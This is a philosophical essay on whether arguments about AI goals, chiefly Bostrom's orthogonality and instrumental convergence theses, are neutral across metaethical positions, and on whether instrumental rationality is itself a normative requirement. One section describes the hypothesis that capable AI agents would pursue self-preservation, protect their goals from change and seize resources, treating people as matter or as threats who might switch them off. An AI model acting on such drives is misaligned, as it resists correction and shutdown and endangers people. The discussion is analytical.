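# Instrumental Rationality and Metaethical Neutrality in Arguments about AI Goals

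## The claim to neutrality and the terms it uses

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, how anyone could know them and how they bear on motivation. These questions are unsettled, and they matter for forecasting what an advanced artificial intelligence would do, because if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent machine might find them and act on them. Some writers on AI risk hold that nobody has to settle this first. They claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that machines with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way. They say both claims take no position in moral philosophy, because they concern only skill at choosing means, not which ends are worth having. The standard statement of this argument is Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

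The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only fundamental goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in its future light cone, the region of space and time that it could ever affect. Suppose someone claims that such a machine could also be superintelligent, meaning far better than any human at working out how to achieve its goals. A moral realist might object that there are truths about right and wrong, which people discover by thinking hard. A machine that thinks much better than people would discover them too, and once it understood that it is wrong to destroy a hospital to make paperclips, it would stop wanting to. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would then be a contradiction, or close to one. The reply is that the claim concerned only the machine's skill at choosing means, not its wisdom or its rationality in the realist's sense. A machine can have that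 skill while lacking whatever it takes to appreciate a moral truth, so the realist can accept the claim without giving up her realism.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions about Bostrom's later book, calls this the "motivating belief objection" and sets out its structure. On this objection, certain true beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them, and the stock of true beliefs grows with intelligence, so a superintelligent being must have some goals and cannot have others. Moral realism supplies the motivating beliefs. The objection therefore assumes that moral truths exist, that grasping them motivates whoever does so, and that intelligence brings this grasp with it. The first two assumptions are metaethical, and the reply grants both for the sake of argument. It denies only the third, through its definition of "intelligence".

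In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the objector's view. An argument that worked only for people who already reject realism would fail to persuade most philosophers, which explains much of the appeal of neutrality. Whether the reply is in fact neutral is a harder question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

### Positions on what morality is

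Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. *Moral Anti-Realism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this independence with a diamond, which consists of carbon whatever people think about it, whereas its value of $1,000 depends on what people think it is worth. For the realist, the wrongness of slavery is like the diamond's being carbon. Some philosophers use the word more loosely. The encyclopedia's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as realists all those who think that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them get the facts right. The stricter sense is the one that matters for the paperclip maximiser, since a moral truth that depended on the machine's own desires would give it no reason to change them.

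Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but they think there are no moral facts. They see "stealing is wrong" roughly as an atheist sees "God loves you", as a real assertion about the world that is false.

Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes and do not primarily describe facts. In A. J. Ayer's early version, someone who says "stealing money is wrong" has done little more than say "stealing money!" in a disapproving tone of voice. Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes as the view that moral sentences express states closer to desire or approval than to belief.

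Immanuel Kant accepted that rational agents must conform to instrumental principles. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains, he argued that conformity to a non-instrumental principle is also essential to rational agency, and that this principle is the basis of morality. If a man borrows money on a promise he means to break, a Kantian accuses him of a failure of reason, even if his plan for getting the money is flawless. She need not accuse him of overlooking some moral fact out in the world.

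These positions differ greatly in how much they challenge the idea of a paperclip maximiser. An error theorist thinks there are no moral facts for the machine to discover. An expressivist will say that anyone who judges the destruction of hospitals to be wrong already disapproves of it, but her view doesn't imply that a clever machine must make that judgement. The realist and the Kantian are the ones who might object, the realist by appealing to what the machine would know and the Kantian by appealing to what it would have to be to count as an agent. A reply that separates planning skill from moral knowledge addresses the realist's objection more directly than the Kantian's.

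Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily brings some motivation to act accordingly. If a woman says that she ought to keep a promise but feels no motivation to keep it, an internalist concludes that she is insincere or does not understand her own words. Critics point to people who are too depressed or weak-willed to care, and to the amoralist, who makes moral judgements with a clear head but is indifferent to them. Internalism requires only some motivation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected the idea that grasping morality's requirements would produce motivation strong enough to override everything else. The realist in the paperclip story therefore assumes more than realism or internalism, because she needs moral understanding to override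 whatever other goals the machine has.

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action always requires a desire. Someone may be certain that an antibiotic will cure her infection and still not take it, because she does not care about being cured. Supporters of the theory include realists, such as Michael Smith and Peter Railton, and many non-cognitivists, so it does not belong to any one of the positions already described. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon reject it.

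Realism, internalism and the Humean theory are hard to hold together. If moral judgements are beliefs, and beliefs alone don't motivate anyone, it is hard to see how moral judgements could necessarily motivate. Non-cognitivists avoid the problem by denying that moral judgements are beliefs. Some realists reject the Humean theory, and others reject internalism. The paperclip objector fits best with the realists who reject the Humean theory, because she expects a discovery by itself to change what the machine wants.

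Philosophers developed the familiar metaethical formulations with humans in mind, and Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that many of them may need substantial revision before they apply to artificial systems. Internalism, for example, concerns sincere judgement, and it is far from clear what would count as sincerity in a planning system.

### Goals, and two readings of instrumental rationality

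A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one, but doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of what people do want. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of Bostrom's first thesis from the same institute, gives the example of a man with a gun to his head. The man's final goal of not getting shot outweighs all his others, and his instrumental goals become whatever the gunman demands. He may put enormous effort into the details of tasks that meant nothing to him a minute earlier. Armstrong points out that the gun has not changed the man's intelligence or ability.

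"Instrumental rationality" can mean a skill or a requirement, and confusing the two causes much of the trouble in this debate. The skill is the ability to predict, plan and find effective means to given goals. A burglar can be good at this, and saying so does not imply that anyone ought to use the skill. The requirement is that an agent ought to take the means to its ends or give up the ends.

Philosophers have worked mostly on the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, and does not intend the means. Many philosophers think that she can repair this by intending the means, abandoning the end or revising the belief. They allow all three because a norm that simply required her to intend the means would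 have unacceptable consequences. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under such a norm, he ought to intend a murder merely because he has an end that calls for one. A norm that also lets him give up that end does not have this consequence. Philosophers call this the wide-scope reading because the "ought" governs the whole combination of attitudes, not just the intention to take the means.

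Exercising the skill well is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the requirement. Suppose a madman intends to start a world war and correctly works out that he will manage it only if he intends to launch a nuclear missile, but refuses to form that intention. His prediction and planning are sound, yet he violates the requirement, which he could satisfy by giving up his intention to start the war. Now suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic and pours tonic into a glass of petrol that she believes is gin. Her beliefs and intentions fit together, so she meets the requirement, even though she has chosen a very bad means to her end.

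Bostrom's account of intelligence plainly has to include skill at finding the means to an end. His first thesis pairs *levels* of intelligence with goals, and it makes sense to say that one planner is vastly better than another at finding means, whereas it is odd to say that one agent is vastly more coherent than another when both take the means to what they intend. This skill is also what makes a machine dangerous. But a machine that can find the means may not take them, so a forecast of what it will do has to cover both its skill and whether it will act on it.

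### The two theses

Bostrom first states the orthogonality thesis by writing, "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He then restates it as the claim that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". The underlying picture is a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a possible artificial agent.

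The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions that Bostrom regards as minor. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for very complex motivations. An agent may only have a set of motivations if they play a working part in its decisions, which also takes processing power. An intelligent mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

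Armstrong writes more bluntly that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". His best counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it might become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a truth about a formal system that the system cannot prove, so each gain in intelligence moves the agent's target out of reach. He therefore defends the narrower claim that agents of high intelligence can exist with more or less any final goals, as long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This claim is about which agents are possible and does not address how an agent might change over time. He also distinguishes the agents that could exist in theory from those people could build. For the latter, he argues only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals, which he thinks preserves nearly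 all of the practical implications.

Bostrom states the most important limit on his thesis in a footnote. The thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and goal are *logically* possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a chosen goal, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligent part. The thesis is therefore not a forecast, and it could be true even if every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind.

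Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom thinks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. In his conclusion, he describes a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi as "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. These engineering claims may well be right, but they are not part of the orthogonality thesis, and accepting the thesis on neutral grounds does not commit a reader to them.

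Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, goal-content integrity (preventing changes to one's own final goals), cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate pi has no feelings about people, but it could use more computers, and people are made of usable matter and might switch it off.

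Bostrom's wording varies in strength. In the abstract, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of goals "will pursue" similar intermediary goals. The section on convergence opens with goals that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue. In the official statement, he claims only that "many" agents are likely to pursue them, and this is the fairest version to hold him to. Even this version is stronger than a claim of logical possibility. An agent is likely to pursue what would help it only if it notices what would help and acts on it. Bostrom relies on intelligence for the noticing. He argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons and act in ways that serve its goals, and here he is using a word, "reasons", that moral philosophers also use.

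### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom says explicitly that the orthogonality thesis is about how motivation relates to intelligence, not to rationality or reason. He explains that some philosophers use "rationality" in a "normatively thicker" sense, by which a person with bizarre enough preferences is irrational however well she plans. His example is Derek Parfit's imaginary man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He also calls this "something like instrumental rationality", which is an unfortunate phrase, but his definition makes clear that he means the skill and not the requirement.

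This definition lets Bostrom concede a great deal. He supposes that there are objective moral facts, that any fully rational agent would comprehend them, and that anyone who fully comprehends them is necessarily motivated to act on them. These claims are far stronger than most realists would accept. He says the orthogonality thesis could still be true if an agent could have impeccable instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty, either one that belongs to rationality proper or one that full comprehension of the moral facts requires. This also concedes something to the Kantian, since it allows that the paperclip maximiser might not be rational. Similarly, he allows that the Humean theory of motivation can support the thesis, then describes ways in which the thesis could be true without it. All of this is conditional. Bostrom has shown where a gap between instrumental skill and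 moral understanding would have to lie, but not that the gap would remain as the skill grows without limit.

He says he prefers the thin concept of intelligence because it is the most relevant one for anyone trying to figure out what different kinds of systems would *do*. Normative questions about their behaviour are important in their own right, he says, but they should not lead people to overlook the possibility that a system could fail substantial normative criteria and still be very powerful. His reasoning is sensible, since a bank that wants to keep burglars out has to know how well they plan but can leave to others the question of whether burglary is irrational.

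Bostrom's reason explains why a forecaster should care about planning skill, but it does not show that a forecaster should care only about planning skill. If understanding moral facts changed how a machine behaved, a forecaster would want to know about that too, for the same reason. The choice of concept settles what the thesis is about but leaves open how much of a machine's behavior the concept captures.

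Armstrong makes the same choice. He compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but the thesis uses the "normatively thinner" concepts of intelligence and final goals instead. He thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", but he keeps the familiar word because it is well established. His test for intelligence is whether an agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations, whatever goes on inside it. This differs slightly from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as a capacity for reasoning, because a capacity for getting results also includes acting on the reasoning.

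Armstrong states one claim in two ways to show how much the vocabulary matters. It sounds plausible to him that all human-designed rational beings would follow the same morality, or one of a small set of moralities, but it seems ridiculous that all human-designed "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. The comparison does suggest that some of the realist's objection is persuasive only because "rational" has favorable associations. But there is as much reason to be suspicious of "algorithm" and "task", which make a reader think of a simple appliance, and neither phrasing is evidence about what a very capable mind would be like.

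The word "must" can mislead in a similar way. Armstrong cites András Kornai, whose work on AI morality started from an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth held that all agents must follow a principle that requires them to respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If "must" states a requirement, the principle doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because agents often break requirements. It conflicts only if every sufficiently capable agent will in fact comply, and that prediction needs separate support.

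Armstrong and Bostrom also treat moral realism differently. Bostrom tries to show that his thesis survives if realism is true. Armstrong acknowledges that the thesis is obviously related to the debate about realism but declines to enter it. He says the debate is contentious and nobody can currently resolve it by experiment, whereas he wants to know which systems of motivation people could actually code into an AI. He even hopes that thinking about AI might inform the debate. He observes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block detonation because people will die, and suggests that asking whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently might show which kinds of agents are susceptible to the arguments of moral realists. Setting the debate aside is a respectable way to divide up the work, but it does not make him neutral in it. If some form of realism did constrain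 which goals a superintelligence could have, Armstrong's conclusion would be wrong.

### Three strengths of neutrality

Calling a claim about AI goals metaethically neutral can mean at least three things, which differ greatly in strength. Below, C stands for the claim and M for a metaethical position.

The least demanding kind of neutrality is compatibility, which requires only that C and M can both be true. Bostrom claims this kind when he says that even intrinsically motivating moral facts "need not undermine" the orthogonality thesis. "It will rain in Oxford tomorrow" is compatible with every metaethical theory, and so is the claim that every superintelligence will be benevolent. An error theorist can accept the claim about superintelligence if she expects engineers to succeed in making every such system benevolent.

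Premise-neutrality requires more: the argument for C must use no premise that M rules out. It is a property of arguments, so a single claim can have one argument that meets the standard and another that does not. Someone might defend the orthogonality thesis by saying that beliefs never motivate on their own, so no belief a machine acquired could give it new final goals. A realist who rejects the Humean theory of motivation could accept the thesis, but not for that reason. This is why it matters to Bostrom that the thesis "does not presuppose" the Humean theory. Premise-neutrality guarantees compatibility if the argument is deductively valid and M is consistent with all of the premises together, not just with each one separately, because whatever is consistent with a set of premises is consistent with what follows from them.

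Confidence-neutrality is the most ambitious of the three. Here, confidence in C should not change with confidence in M. In terms of probability:

P(C | M) = P(C | not-M)

A person who became convinced of M overnight would wake up exactly as sure of C as before.

An argument can be premise-neutral even if confidence in its conclusion depends substantially on metaethics. Let M be the view that there are moral facts which decisively motivate anyone who understands them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of 0.99 if M is false and 0.80 if M is true, because if M is true the thesis could fail in another way, perhaps because planning skill at a high enough level always brings moral understanding with it. If she thinks M is as likely as not, her confidence in the thesis is 0.895. If she comes to think M is 90 per cent likely, it drops to 0.819. She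 has found no premise in Bostrom's argument that M denies. Her confidence drops because she was never certain of his premise that an agent can have planning skill without moral understanding, and that premise matters more if M is true.

Bostrom's phrases ("could still be true", "need not undermine", "does not presuppose") support compatibility and suggest premise-neutrality, but they do not amount to confidence-neutrality. A reader who concludes from the paper that metaethics is irrelevant to the whole question goes further than Bostrom does. Armstrong comes close to conceding that confidence in the orthogonality thesis varies with metaethics when he remarks that a moral anti-realist might find the thesis too evident to need defending. If anti-realists have reason to find it evident and realists have reason to want an argument, then confidence in it does vary in this way.

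Philosophical Disquisitions responds to this differently. It leans towards some version of the motivating belief objection, but also finds decent arguments against both moral realism and motivational internalism. It concludes that, given the risks, people should for now proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis is true. This advice does not need confidence-neutrality. The thesis can become less likely as the objection becomes more likely, and the precaution is still justified as long as the remaining chance of disaster is large enough.

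## Whether instrumental rationality is itself a normative idea

Bostrom's claim to neutrality depends on a contrast between ends and means. Moral philosophers disagree about which ends are worth having, but it seems to take no moral philosophy to say that a woman who wants to catch the 9.15 train should leave the house by nine. Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard both attacked this contrast in the 1990s. If people ought to take the means to their ends, then at least one "ought" applies to them whatever they want, and this is the feature of moral requirements that sceptics about morality find hard to believe in. A writer who treats instrumental rationality as a requirement may therefore have taken a side in metaethics without noticing.

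### Coherence and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that someone may be asking when he asks what it would be rational for a person to do. One is what would make her attitudes and actions fit together. The other is what she has reason to do, which is what she wants to know when she asks a friend for advice. Philosophers usually state the instrumental requirement as a requirement of coherence. It forbids a person to intend at time *t* to do E and believe at *t* that she will do E only if she intends at *t* to do M, while not intending at *t* to do M.

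The wording is this precise because looser versions would wrongly count some people as incoherent. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe she can't do it without causing pain, but she can coherently not intend the pain, since she expects the tooth to come out either way. She does have to intend to use her instruments. A new doctoral student who intends to get her degree need not intend today to submit the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. And someone who intends to go to Alaska can coherently refuse to fly if she thinks a ship would also get her there. Joseph Raz has noted that, with conditions this narrow, people may rarely get the chance to be instrumentally incoherent.

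A person can become more coherent by forming an intention she has strong reason not to form. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she will do so only if she now intends to poison the office coffee, but she does not intend to poison it. She also knows that she ought to give up the murder. She is incoherent, and she could fix this equally well by deciding to use the poison or by giving up the murder. Her reasons, however, strongly favour giving up the murder and strongly oppose using the poison. If she decides to use it, her attitudes will fit together better, but she will be further from doing what she has reason to do. If she cannot give up the intention to kill, it is best for her to remain incoherent by not intending to use the poison.

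That verdict assumes that her reasons do not simply follow her desires. On a desire-based theory, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires taken as a whole, so a woman who wanted her boss dead above all else might have reason to poison the coffee. On a value-based theory, their reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whether or not they want it. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser's plan to turn a hospital into paperclips may be coherent, but the maximiser has a reason to carry it out only on the desire-based theory.

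### Hampton's argument from authority

Many people doubt that there are objective moral requirements, because they see no room for them in a scientific picture of the world, but still think it obvious that people should take the means to their ends. In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Hampton set out to show that this combination of views is inconsistent. She attacked the assumptions that we can understand instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority and that a scientific world view needs no such appeal.

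Hampton's argument starts from a premise that hardly anyone disputes, that a person with an end ought to take the means to it or give it up. This "ought" does not depend on any particular desire. It applies to someone who wants to become a doctor and to someone who wants to rob a bank, and neither can escape it by saying they don't care about being instrumentally rational. Its authority therefore cannot come from the desire that supplies the end. However much a hypothetical "ought" depends on a desire, Hampton wrote, "it is still not the same as a desire". But naturalists object to morality because moral requirements are supposed to bind people regardless of what they want. They must either stop rejecting moral requirements on that ground or reject the instrumental requirement too.

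Hampton's argument does not show that there are any moral requirements. She herself called the authority of the instrumental norm "metaphysically occult", and someone who objects to occult authority can reject both the instrumental norm and moral requirements. If her premises are true, she showed that this objection counts against both or neither.

A naturalist might try to avoid the choice by supposing that everyone has a standing desire to take the means to their ends. But that desire would be a contingent fact about human psychology, and the requirement is supposed to apply even to anyone who lacks it. Philosophers trace a second difficulty to a puzzle by Lewis Carroll, in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise still refuses to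 draw the conclusion, and more premises of the same kind won't help because he doesn't apply them. Likewise, a man who never moves from his ends to the means won't improve if he acquires the extra end of being instrumentally rational, because he won't act on that one either.

The puzzle shows that instrumental rationality can't be just one more end, but not that it must be an objective norm. It could instead be a disposition or capacity that people exercise on whatever ends they have. That possibility is very close to the skill reading, and it leaves open why anyone should exercise the capacity.

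*Defending Instrumental Reason* (Mintoff 1998) answers Hampton by comparing means-end reasoning with deduction. Someone who believes that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale ought to believe that Moby Dick is a mammal, or revise one of the other beliefs. Few naturalists think that accepting this norm commits them to anything occult, and Mintoff argues that the authority of instrumental norms is no more problematic than that of deductive ones. Hampton also charges that only something non-natural could explain how instrumental norms move people to act. Mintoff replies that a naturalist can explain this in much the same way as she explains how people draw the conclusions that follow from their beliefs.

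Mintoff's comparison helps a naturalist whose only worry was that instrumental norms are stranger than anything else she accepts, but it doesn't explain where the authority of deductive norms comes from. If deductive norms also apply to people regardless of what they want, Hampton could welcome the comparison, since she thought that a scientific outlook itself depends on objective authority. Deductive norms are also less secure than they look. Raz doubts that a person with inconsistent beliefs always ought to revise one of them, since she may see that a logical paradox makes her beliefs inconsistent even though there is no particular belief she ought to give up. The comparison is therefore good evidence that instrumental norms are as respectable as deductive ones, but a thorough sceptic can doubt both.

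### Korsgaard's argument that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends. Accepting only the instrumental requirement may look modest, but if she is right, it is incoherent.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, sets out Korsgaard's reasoning as one dilemma inside another. It begins with the idea that a principle can guide people only if they can violate it. Korsgaard thinks Hume took a person's end to be whatever she wants most, and what she wants most to be whatever she actually pursues. On this view, a woman who swears off sugar and then eats a cake had the cake as her end all along. She cannot violate the instrumental principle, so it cannot guide her. To avoid this result,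 a defender of the principle has to distinguish a person's ends from what she actually pursues.

He might say her ends are the things she has reason to want, but then he is judging ends as well as means. Or he might say they are the things she *really* wants, rather than what tempts her at the moment. Korsgaard argues that this also goes beyond instrumental rationality. Anyone who criticises the woman for eating the cake must think she ought to pursue what she really wants even when she would rather not, and that does not follow from a principle about means alone.

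Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, uses similar reasoning against economists and philosophers who think that instrumental rationality directs people to maximise the satisfaction of their desires. The instrumental principle does not tell anyone to prefer overall satisfaction to a particular thing they want badly. An addict, for example, obviously wants heroin in one familiar sense, and Korsgaard thinks that anyone who replies that he doesn't really want it is relying on a view about what it is rational to want.

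Hubin replies that a Humean can separate ends from pursuits without judging anyone's ultimate ends. His example is Amelia, who wants above all a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She holds her tongue because she believes harmony will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her mother would help. Amelia is pursuing harmony, which does nothing for her end. A Humean can advise her to change course by appealing only to what she values. He can even advise her to stop wanting a healthy relationship, if it is unattainable and longing for it uses up effort that her other ends need.

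Amelia's case answers the charge that Humean advice can never correct anyone, but it less clearly answers Korsgaard, who distinguishes making a mistake from being irrational. Like the woman who mistook petrol for gin, Amelia has her facts wrong, but nothing is wrong with her will, and Hubin accepts that her failure to change course does not count against her practical rationality. The harder case for the Humean is someone who knows what would serve her end, still has that end, and does nothing.

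Hubin's other reply concerns the claim that a person ought to pursue what she really wants. He says that this restates the neo-Humean theory, so a neo-Humean who asserts it has not gone beyond his own view. But he concedes that the theory has two parts. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that reasons pass from ends to means. The second is that reasons originate in an agent's own contingent attitudes, such as what she values for its own sake, and this is not an instrumental principle.

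Warren Quinn doubted that such attitudes could supply reasons. He imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, though not because he wants to hear music or news. Quinn could not see how this disposition gave the man even a slight reason to turn on a radio. Hubin agrees about the radios but denies that such a disposition amounts to valuing anything, just as a man who tends to fall asleep in department meetings need not value doing so. His answer matters for artificial agents because a machine that turns things into paperclips whenever it can may be more like the radio man than like Amelia. If so, even a neo-Humean could deny that the machine has any reason to make paperclips.

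Korsgaard's argument therefore succeeds against the view that the instrumental principle is the whole of practical reason, and Hubin's own division of the theory supports her. But the dilemma does not establish her conclusion that there must be required ends. A rule that gives people reason to pursue whatever they value concerns more than means, yet it does not require anyone to value a particular thing.

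Korsgaard's positive account is meant to close this gap. She says that willing an end means committing oneself to realising it, and so giving oneself a law. On her view, someone who always lets timidity or idleness derail her never really wills anything, so there is no agent, only a succession of desires. Critics reply that this gives a person reason not to be incoherent all the time, but no reason to be coherent on a particular occasion. R. Jay Wallace adds that people sometimes pursue ends they see nothing good in, and can be instrumentally rational or irrational in doing so.

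### Denying that there is a norm

Hampton's argument leaves the naturalist free to give up the instrumental norm. Most philosophers have regarded giving it up as absurd, but Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, thinks it is right. He proposes two tests that any genuine command of reason must pass. The possible violation test requires that it be at least logically possible to disobey the command. The reasonable expectation test requires that anyone using her reason be able to see that the command is legitimate, and that nobody can intelligibly challenge it.

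He then revises the everyday version of the norm, that you ought to perform an action if it is a means to an end you desire, so that it passes the test of reasonable expectation. It would be unreasonable to demand that people do what they cannot do, what they do not know would help, or all of a dozen things when any one would be enough. The norm should therefore cover only actions that a person believes are possible for her and necessary for her end. Like the wide-scope reading, it must also allow her to drop the end. And it cannot apply to everything people desire, because someone who values world peace, but believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population, does not have to stop valuing peace.

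Finlay therefore replaces desire with intention. In his final version of the norm, if a person intends an end and believes that some action is the necessary means to it and that she can perform it, she ought to intend the action or stop intending the end. He thinks this is obviously reasonable and captures what people mean by an instrumental norm, but he argues that nobody can violate it.

His reason is that to intend an end just is to intend to act so as to bring it about. Suppose a woman crossing a dark room intends to spot the kitten on the floor to avoid stepping on it, and believes that she can spot it only by turning on the light. As long as she intends to spot the kitten, she will direct her efforts towards turning on the light, and that is all it takes for her to intend to turn it on. If she does not intend to turn it on, she no longer intends to spot the kitten. She may also know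 that the light will startle the fish, but she does not intend that, because startling the fish is not a means of spotting the kitten.

The usual examples of instrumental irrationality do not trouble Finlay. A smoker who has resolved to quit can have one more cigarette and still quit tomorrow, so abstaining now is not a necessary means to his end. If he has resolved never to smoke again from this moment, then in Finlay's view he abandons the resolution when he lights up, whatever he tells himself. John Broome's example is more difficult. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that he must intend to go out through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. Finlay would have to say that the man no longer intended to live. Perhaps he didn't, but the only reason to insist on this is Finlay's account of intention, which the example was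 meant to test.

Finlay also acknowledges that people keep intentions they are not thinking about. Someone in a rage may overlook an end she still has, and he allows that this may look like a real violation. He suggests that it is a failure of memory, or that she does not really intend the end at that moment. Both answers are possible, but they show that his case depends heavily on a disputed theory of what intentions are.

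Hubin questions the possible violation test itself. A man at a lecture might wrongly think he has found a fallacy in the speaker's proof, and keep quiet because he follows a rule against exposing speakers' fallacies in public. The proof is valid, so he could not have broken the rule, yet it guided him. This shows that a rule can guide someone on an occasion when he cannot break it. But the example does not answer Finlay's complaint that nobody could break the instrumental norm on any occasion.

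Finlay still has to explain why people constantly tell one another what they ought to do to get what they want. He says that every "ought" is relative to some end. For example, a man watching a crime documentary may exclaim that the murderer should have used a gun. He has briefly taken up the murderer's point of view and said what would have served the murderer's end, without endorsing murder or reporting a command of reason. On this account, claims about what someone ought to do relative to an end are often true, but they have authority for her only so far as she cares about that end.

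In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Raz reached a less radical conclusion. He accepts that people can be instrumentally incoherent, but denies that they thereby fail to do something they have reason to do. Reasons to take the means come from reasons to pursue the end, and merely having an end adds nothing to them. Incoherence indicates that someone's rational capacities are not working well, just as misreading a road sign in good light indicates poor eyesight. Good eyesight is valuable because it generally helps people find their way, but it doesn't follow that every use of it is valuable. Similarly, the woman who cannot shake off her intention to kill her boss has no reason to use her rational capacities well in carrying it out.

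Critics object that incoherence seems to call for a response, whereas a mere evaluation does not. People who notice that they are failing to take the means to their ends feel some pressure to change. Niko Kolodny explains this pressure without supposing that there is a reason to be coherent as such. He suggests that when someone points out their incoherence, people feel pressure from what they already believe about their reasons, and those beliefs may be false. His explanation does not cover every case, because the woman who knows that she ought to give up the murder still seems to get something right when she settles on the poison. But Raz's position shows that someone can use the whole vocabulary of instrumental rationality while denying that it describes what people ought to do.

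### Whether instrumentalism wins by default

Instrumentalists often present their view as the default for a cautious person who declines to believe in anything more ambitious. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, the view that practical rationality is wholly instrumental was once common. The article gives David Gauthier and James Dreier as examples and cites Robert Nozick to illustrate how dominant the view seemed. If instrumentalism were the default, Bostrom could rely on the instrumental requirement and leave the burden of proof to anyone who claimed that rationality requires more.

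Dreier argues for the special status of instrumental rationality by analogy with Carroll's Tortoise. Nobody can give the Tortoise a reason to believe a conclusion by offering him premises, because he will not draw inferences from them. In the same way, Dreier argues, nobody can give practical reasons to someone who refuses to move from ends to means. He concludes that one must accept instrumental rationality to be receptive to reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

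The conclusion does not follow, because even if people need a certain disposition to respond to reasons, we can infer nothing from this about which reasons they have. Someone who never draws inferences will respond poorly to evidence, but it would be odd to conclude that the evidence gives him no reason to believe anything, or that all evidence is really about inference.

It is also unclear what the supposed default view is. If it is only that reasons pass from ends to means, it implies that nobody has any practical reasons, because there are no reasons to pass on until something else gives people reason to pursue an end. If it is also that people have reason to pursue what they desire, it gives them practical reasons, but it includes a claim about ends that a value-based theorist denies. That claim may be true, but it needs a defence as much as its rival does.

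The position is no more secure if it concerns coherence. Someone who intends to spend all of Saturday in Paris and all of it in Rome, knowing she cannot do both, seems as incoherent as someone who ignores the means to her end. So does someone who believes she ought to apologise but does not intend to. Instrumentalists cannot easily appeal to Hume either, since on one influential reading he held that intentions and actions can never be contrary to reason, even when people ignore the means to their ends.

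### What the requirement costs each metaethical position

If someone ignores Bostrom's definition and reads his claims about instrumental rationality as claims about the normative requirement, whether she can accept them depends on her metaethics.

A realist can accept the instrumental requirement as one more normative truth. Korsgaard has argued that this explains nothing, because a sceptic can ask why she should apply this truth to her actions, and can ask the same about any further truth the realist offers in reply. The realist can answer that a normative truth is by its nature about how one must act, so someone who grants it and still asks why she should act accordingly hasn't understood it. That answer seems fair. But if the realist also holds a value-based theory of reasons, she can accept that a paperclip maximiser would be entirely coherent and meet the requirement, but she will deny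 that it has any reason to do what it does for the sake of paperclips, including seizing resources.

The error theorist has the most serious problem. If she rejects moral facts because nothing could have authority over people regardless of what they want, she has the same reason to reject the instrumental requirement. She could look for an objection that applies only to morality, or she could follow Raz and treat instrumental rationality as a standard of good functioning that gives nobody a reason to meet it. John Brunero offers a similar option. He points out that when a person is instrumentally incoherent, either her belief about the means is false or her intention will fail, and an error theorist can accept this without positing any mysterious authority. But she cannot keep an authoritative instrumental "ought" on the ground that it is obvious, because moral realists say the same of the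 moral "ought".

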